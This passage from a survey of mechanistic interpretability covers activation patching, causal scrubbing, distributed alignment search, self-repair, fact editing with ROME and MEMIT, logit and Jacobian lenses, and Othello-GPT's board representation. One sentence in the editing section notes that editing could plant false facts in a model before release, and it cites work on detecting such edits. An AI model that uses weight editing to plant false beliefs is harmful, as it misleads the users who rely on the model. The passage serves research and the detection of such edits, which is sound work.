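Interventions give stronger evidence, but the result can depend on how the researcher sets them up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda repeated earlier experiments with different settings. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, while others swap those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

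Noise may put the model into states it never normally reaches. In the indirect object task, the name mover heads usually give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, fully recovered the model's performance after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

The results also depend on the measure used and the token corrupted. In one experiment, the corrupted prompt left the correct name with a probability of 0.03. A head that works against the correct name could lower this by 0.03 at most, so measuring probability missed one of the two negative name movers. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three.

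Some studies patch several neighbouring layers together. In GPT-2 XL, this produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, so a high peak doesn't show that any one layer is important. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers before groups of layers.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation at once, rather than one component at a time as patching does. If the explanation is correct, certain activations can be replaced without hurting the model's performance. The method replaces as many of these as possible at the same time and measures how much performance drops.

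Suppose a network takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a third input $c$ that is true or false. It answers "yes" only if $a$ equals $b$ and $c$ is true. Someone claims that the network first computes whether $a$ equals $b$, stores the result in an activation $h$, and then combines it with $c$. For the input (3, 3, true), scrubbing replaces:

- $h$ with its value on a random input where the numbers are also equal, such as (8, 8, false);
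- the activation that carries $c$ with its value on a random input where $c$ is also true, such as (2, 6, true);
- all other activations with their values on an unrelated input, such as (4, 9, false).

If the claim is right, the network still outputs "yes". If $h$ were only a copy of $a$ that a later layer compared with $b$, the network would now compare 8 with 9 and output "no". Redwood used activations from other inputs because replacing a component's activations with zeros or averages removes their normal variation. Resampling keeps this variation but breaks its connection with the current input.

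Redwood scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. In one explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, two heads test whether the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and close brackets, while a third tests whether a bracket ever closes before it opens. The full explanation, which also described how the heads get their information, scored 72%. Less detailed versions scored 84% and 88%, as expected, because each added detail allows more replacements.

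The simple account of induction heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on ordinary web text. A revised account, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes for information, recovered 86%. The 35% is a poor result for the best-known circuit in the field, but it doesn't show that the original account was wrong about artificial repeated sequences.

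It is less clear how bad a score of 35% is. A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, admitted he was confused about what the percentages meant. The method can also be too lenient. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it may give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris wrote that it had mainly produced negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and proposed judging methods by how useful they are on practical tasks. Another researcher in the same discussion reported that the explanation of networks trained on modular addition had held up well under causal scrubbing.

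### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal abstraction* also requires the output to change when it should. It treats an explanation as a simple algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Changing part of the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

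Researchers test this with activation patching, which copies an activation from a "source" run into a "base" run. The table shows what the earlier network would output after $h$ is copied this way, depending on what $h$ represents.

| Base input | Source input | $h$ represents "$a$ equals $b$" | $h$ represents $a$ | $h$ represents $a$ and $b$ separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, true) | (7, 7, false) | yes | no | yes |
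| (3, 7, true) | (7, 2, false) | no | yes | no |

Copying all of $h$ rules out that $h$ represents only $a$, but doesn't show whether $h$ stores a comparison of the two numbers or a separate copy of each. If it stores separate copies, some part of $h$ should carry only $a$. Copying just that part in the second row would give (7, 7, true), and the answer would be "yes".

A researcher may not know where to look for such a part, because it need not coincide with particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$". Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

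$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. For the input (0, 1), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". If $h_1$ represented $p$, copying it from the second run into the first should produce "true", but the total is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the output is still "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees before the copy makes the first coordinate exactly $p$, and copying that coordinate produces "true".

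*Distributed alignment search* learns the rotation:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and a place in the network where the variable might be.
2. Rotate the activations there, copy some of the rotated coordinates from a source run into a base run, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the answers match more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

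The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the two answers match. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, answering "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They found variables for the two comparisons that scored 100%, and could not break these down into representations of the separate inputs. In a language model that had learned to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", an apparent variable for the relation also scored 100% but turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words.

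### Alpaca and the price limits

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so the model's answers alone could not show which one it used.

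| Variable in the algorithm | Score with a random rotation | Best score with a learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two limits as a single interval | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two algorithms with high scores are compatible, since they differ only in how much of the calculation they include. A rotation learned with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 on the limits 2.51 and 5.51. Scores also stayed high, at 0.83, when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

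These transfer tests matter because each rotation matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, enough for the search to find patterns by chance. On an untrained network of the same design, the search reached a score of 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That score fell to zero in the transfer tests. The results are good evidence that Alpaca represents whether a price lies above or below a limit. They don't show how it determines this from the digits, and the search could only compare algorithms that someone had already thought of.

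### Self-repair

Backup heads like those in GPT-2 can make an important component look unimportant when researchers ablate it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and its *total effect*, the amount that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because the ablation might also disrupt later layers.

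"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found two reasons why ablating an attention layer can lower the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer had contributed. First, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The paper named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. For example, suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit of "Rome". After its ablation, a later attention layer adds an extra 1.2 and the MLP layers subtract 0.9 less. The logit falls by only 0.9, so the network has repaired 70% of the damage. Repair averaged about 70% in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

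Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. Self-repair is also a problem for automated searches that remove components one after another, because each later measurement is taken on a network already compensating for earlier removals.

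### Dormant pathways

Patching along a direction can make an unused part of the network appear important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't connect to the output, the second connects to the output but is always zero, and only the third passes $x$ to the output.

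To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes the base activations to

$$h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ doesn't involve the third unit. Patching along $v$ from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if $v$ carried the input. But the output changes because the patch uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

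The team looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, first in the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the circuit, and then in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model. If a direction carries the order of the names, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference.

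| What the team patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream passed this test, while the one in the MLP block lost most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP block even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

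Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the Stanford group behind distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that such directions are real features of the network's geometry. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. After they removed the disconnected part of its direction, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject a correct answer.

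That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. When that direction is scaled to length 1, as in the formula above, the output is 5. But the misleading direction also passes the test, because this network has only one output and both reduce to the same direction. The toy example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

The reply is more convincing about the experiments on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues treat a score of about 4% as finding nothing, so a careful user of their method would have discarded the MLP direction. They also point out that in a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. However, the logit difference, the measure Makelov and colleagues preferred, did detect a real change. A 46.7% fall from its average value cuts the odds on the correct name from about 33 to 1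 to about 6 to 1. They preferred this measure because several components often share a signal, and three components with an effect this large would reverse the answer.

The two teams got very similar measurements and mostly disagree about what to conclude from them. The result for the whole MLP block is strong evidence that the block doesn't carry the signal in normal use, whatever one calls the direction inside it.

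### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. Since researchers know what each part of the compiled network is for, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit-finding algorithm on two such networks.

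Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Testing on them can reveal problems with a method, but a method that passes may still fail on trained networks, whose weights are less orderly.

For trained models, researchers have to test whether a circuit has the properties it should. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests for three of these properties: the circuit should be faithful, it should be minimal, and the behaviour should be localised in it. It applied them to six published circuits. Removing 20% of the edges from two of these circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

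Researchers had usually tested new methods on one or two tasks and models, which made the methods hard to compare. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares them across a wider range of both. *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings together code for methods that researchers had released in incompatible formats. It also says that the same few tasks keep recurring partly because many methods need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which are hard to make from ordinary data.

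### Several explanations for one behaviour

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These have different intermediate steps, so they are different claims about the mechanism.

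In one study, researchers found many parts of a network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and several valid interpretations of the same part. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching variables in the network, both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places. Stricter scoring can't solve this problem, because the conflicting explanations already had perfect scores.

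Language models appear to have a similar problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied reasonable choices in the analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The results are compatible because the studies varied different things, but the second result is more worrying.

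*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than resampling their activations did.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples from two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms. Existing methods returned a single circuit that combined the two mechanisms but could still be highly faithful. The paper proposes grouping examples by mechanism before looking for circuits. Paraphrasing the prompts can also change which circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will remain stable when the dataset changes,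 although a stable circuit could still be one of several that fit.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. This is reasonable when the alternatives are interchangeable, as in the Pythia study. It is harder to defend when they aren't, because auditors who rely on different circuits may reach different conclusions about the model.

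## Factual knowledge: where it is stored and whether it can be edited

The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" does not contain the word "Rome", so the model has to supply it from its weights. Researchers wanted to know which weights hold such a fact, how the model retrieves it, and which weights to edit to change its answer. Much early work assumed that the best place to edit a fact was where the model stored it.

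### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP blocks work as a kind of memory. Leaving out constant terms, a block's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Each neuron $i$ has a "key" $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and a "value" $v_i$, which it adds to the stream when active. (These keys are separate from the ones in attention heads.)

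The team took 160 random neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that most activated each one. Annotators found a recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers, the fragments often ended in the same word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. These patterns are weak evidence by themselves, because annotators in the later BERT study found patterns just as often for random directions.

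The team also used the unembedding matrix to find the token that each neuron's value promoted most, and compared it with the word that came next in the neuron's top fragment. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. So some neurons link a pattern to its next word, but most don't do so this directly. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per block, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. A fact could therefore be spread over many neurons.

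Interest in this view has revived, along with the case for interpreting neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the result stated in its title.

### Tracing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers involved in recalling particular facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, is activation patching with a noisy prompt. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The team added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

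Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream just before the prediction helped, as expected. Surprisingly, restoring it at the last token of the subject's name also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

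The team then held the MLP blocks at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, which showed that the effect depended on later MLP blocks processing the restored information. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP blocks take the subject's name as input and add stored facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The size of the MLP peak is less certain, since Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they did not use noise.

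### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this account, the team tried to change a fact by editing one MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the block's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key vector $k$, made up of all the neurons' activations, into an output $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over a set of short random contexts.
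2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ and other keys produce nearly the same outputs as before.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

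The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among the block's keys. Suppose keys have only two coordinates, $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. For a subject with key $(a, b)$, the edit then adds a fraction $0.1a + 0.9b$ of the change from $Wk_*$ to $v_*$. The Space Needle, whose key is $k_*$, gets the whole change, while a subject with key $(1, 0)$ gets a tenth of it. Without $C$, that subject would get half. The formula thus limits changes to other facts by relying more on directions that are rare among their keys.

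In one test, the team edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model described Curie as a physician in several contexts, and the edit did not also change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

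### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. Instead of requiring an exact match for each new fact, MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. The change to a layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

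where the columns of $K_1$ are the new facts' keys, $R$ contains the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ summarises the old keys. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT spreads the change over six layers.

The table gives results on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that the ROME team created to test edits. The first two scores are the percentage of prompts for which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The last is the percentage of prompts about similar, unedited subjects for which it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer.

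| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, applied repeatedly | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each test compares two answers, so ROME's scores of about 50% after 10,000 edits are no better than chance. MEMIT kept most of its accuracy, although it made the model's answers about similar subjects somewhat less accurate.

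### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to support an argument that runs as follows:

1. Causal tracing finds the layers that store a fact.
2. The best way to change a fact is to edit the layers that store it.
3. Tracing therefore shows which layers to edit.

Meng and colleagues had some evidence for this. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, close to where the tracing effect peaked. But the averages can agree even if tracing doesn't predict where an individual fact is best edited. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with editing success separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

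"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023) found almost no relationship between a layer's causal tracing effect and the success of editing that layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. However, the result also held for other measures of success, other editing methods and a second dataset.

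The team then tried tasks closer to tracing, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In the closest task, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject. Tracing helped most there, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Both premises are doubtful. Restoring an activation shows that it carries information about the fact, but earlier layers may have put that information there. Because the residual stream is a sum, a layer that never stored the fact can also add a vector that overrides it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but it is poor evidence that the layer held the old one.

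Tracing helped identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, but in practice researchers can now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer without it.

### Facts that follow from an edit

A model that places the Space Needle in Paris should also change its answer about which country the tower is in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of thousands of edits to test such implications. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then:

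- name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe;
- give Carminowe's profession when asked about the profession of Prince's sibling;
- include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- give the new sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson" too;
- still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling;
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

The evaluation included only edits that had successfully changed the fact itself, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third method ranged from 38% to 66%. The methods handled alternative names well but often failed on logical implications. ROME's accuracy on logical implications in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

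Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. This shows that the model could often infer the consequences of a fact when the prompt contained it. But the fact has to be repeated in every prompt, whereas an edit is meant to be permanent.

When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth of cases. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or none. The failed edits therefore also disrupted related knowledge.

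### Knowledge editing since 2023

Repeated editing caused further damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited models repeatedly and found that they first lost other facts gradually and then broke down abruptly. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

Another weakness of MEMIT is that its keys depend only on the subject, so two new facts about the same person share a key but need different outputs. One matrix can't produce both, so the least-squares solution is a compromise. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites MEMIT-Merge, a variant that addresses this conflict, and ChainEdit, a method that uses logical rules to extend edits to related facts. The paper's title suggests that ripple effects are still a research problem.

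The methods may also depend on the type of model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that ROME, MEMIT and two later methods, AlphaEdit and PMET, all make assumptions about how models store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that recall in models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention. MLP edits might still work in Qwen, since Hase and colleagues found that edits can work away from where a fact seems to be stored.

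Someone could also use editing to plant false information in a model before distributing it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of ROME's update leaves a trace in the weights that others can use to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed.

### How a model retrieves a fact

Because of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models retrieve facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Their main method, *attention knockout*, prevents the last position from attending to chosen words over a range of layers.

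Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Together with other tests, this suggested a three-step process:

1. Early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the stream at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position of the prompt.
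3. Attention heads in upper layers use the relation to select "Apple" from the subject's stream.

To check the first step, the team converted the subject's residual stream into vocabulary scores. At the last token of "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Disabling early MLP layers cut the proportion of related words among the top tokens by about 88%, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30%.

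For the last step, they measured what each layer added at the final position. On 68.2% of prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's residual stream, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the link between subject and answer also appeared in the weights of an attention head.

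Some knowledge therefore seems to be in attention weights, which ROME and MEMIT do not edit. On this account, MLP layers supply the candidates and attention weights help to choose among them, so there may be no single layer that stores a fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a still more complicated process, in which recall is the sum of several independent mechanisms.

### Looking for facts in neurons

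None of this explains how neurons in the early MLP layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this using a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They wanted to understand how a model stores and looks up such facts in superposition.

A simplified version of the lookup of an athlete's sport used only five MLP layers from a trained language model. These layers took the combined vectors for the athlete's name and produced a representation of the sport, from which a simple linear readout gave the right answer 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes. The layers have to respond to the whole name, because Michael Phelps is a swimmer and Jordan Spieth is a golfer, but Michael Jordan played basketball.

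The team ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the neurons looked up facts, but said it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the process. This is discouraging because the researchers had isolated a small, accurate part of the model and knew exactly what it computed. Facts may be an especially hard case. An algorithm such as modular addition follows a rule that a researcher can discover, but knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so there may be no explanation of the lookup much shorter than the list of facts.

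### Watching an answer form

Other researchers studied how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. The *logit lens*, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the model's final step to the residual stream of an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final normalisation. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, this gives the token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Geva and colleagues read the Iron Man tokens the same way.

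The logit lens assumes that early layers represent information in the same format as the last one, which often isn't true. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) addressed this with a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This *tuned lens* worked in earlier layers and came closer to the final output. But a lens trained to predict the final answer may show that answer before the model has computed it, and hide the steps in between.

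In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how small changes to the stream at one layer affect the final layer, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

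The average covers the current position $t$ and all later positions $t'$, so the lens shows words that an activation tends to make the model produce now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In its middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

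The team also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Weight edits had lacked this kind of consistency, although the swap lasts for only one run. Swaps were also unreliable in general, with 76 of 192 succeeding across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers.

The lens is less informative about how a model retrieves a single fact. The team found that one-step recall could work without the representations the lens detects, and classed it as "automatic" processing. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, where much of the enrichment in Geva and colleagues' account takes place, and its basic version covers only single-token concepts.

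The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may not extend to small models. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. In October 2026, Anthropic described a new version, the J++ lens, in a preliminary update. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards groups that give poor readouts. In the team's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

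In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a researcher who wanted to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models expected it to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

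## World models and truth: what a model represents about the world

A model could store the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome as an isolated association between words, or it could have something like a map on which Rome also lies south of Milan. Researchers use the term *world model* for an internal structure that mirrors how the parts of a situation relate to one another. To show that a model represents a situation, a researcher needs evidence that the model's activations contain information about the situation and that the model uses this information. The information must also change when the situation changes, not just when something correlated with it does.

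The truth of a statement is harder to study than a location because it is easy to confuse with what the model believes and with what it is likely to say. A model whose training data ended before an election may wrongly believe that the old president is still in office. A model playing a flat-earther will probably say things it doesn't believe. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that, of all countries, Llama-2-70B gives France the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in", although this makes the sentence false.

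Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. In practice, they often credit a model with a belief if it answers related questions consistently in a neutral setting. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, takes roughly this approach and reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. Each square was a token, and the model received no information about the rules or the board.

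Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It couldn't have achieved this by memorising games. When the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the error rate was still 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%. A nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, but its error on the untrained network stayed at about 26%, so Othello-GPT must have done most of the computation.

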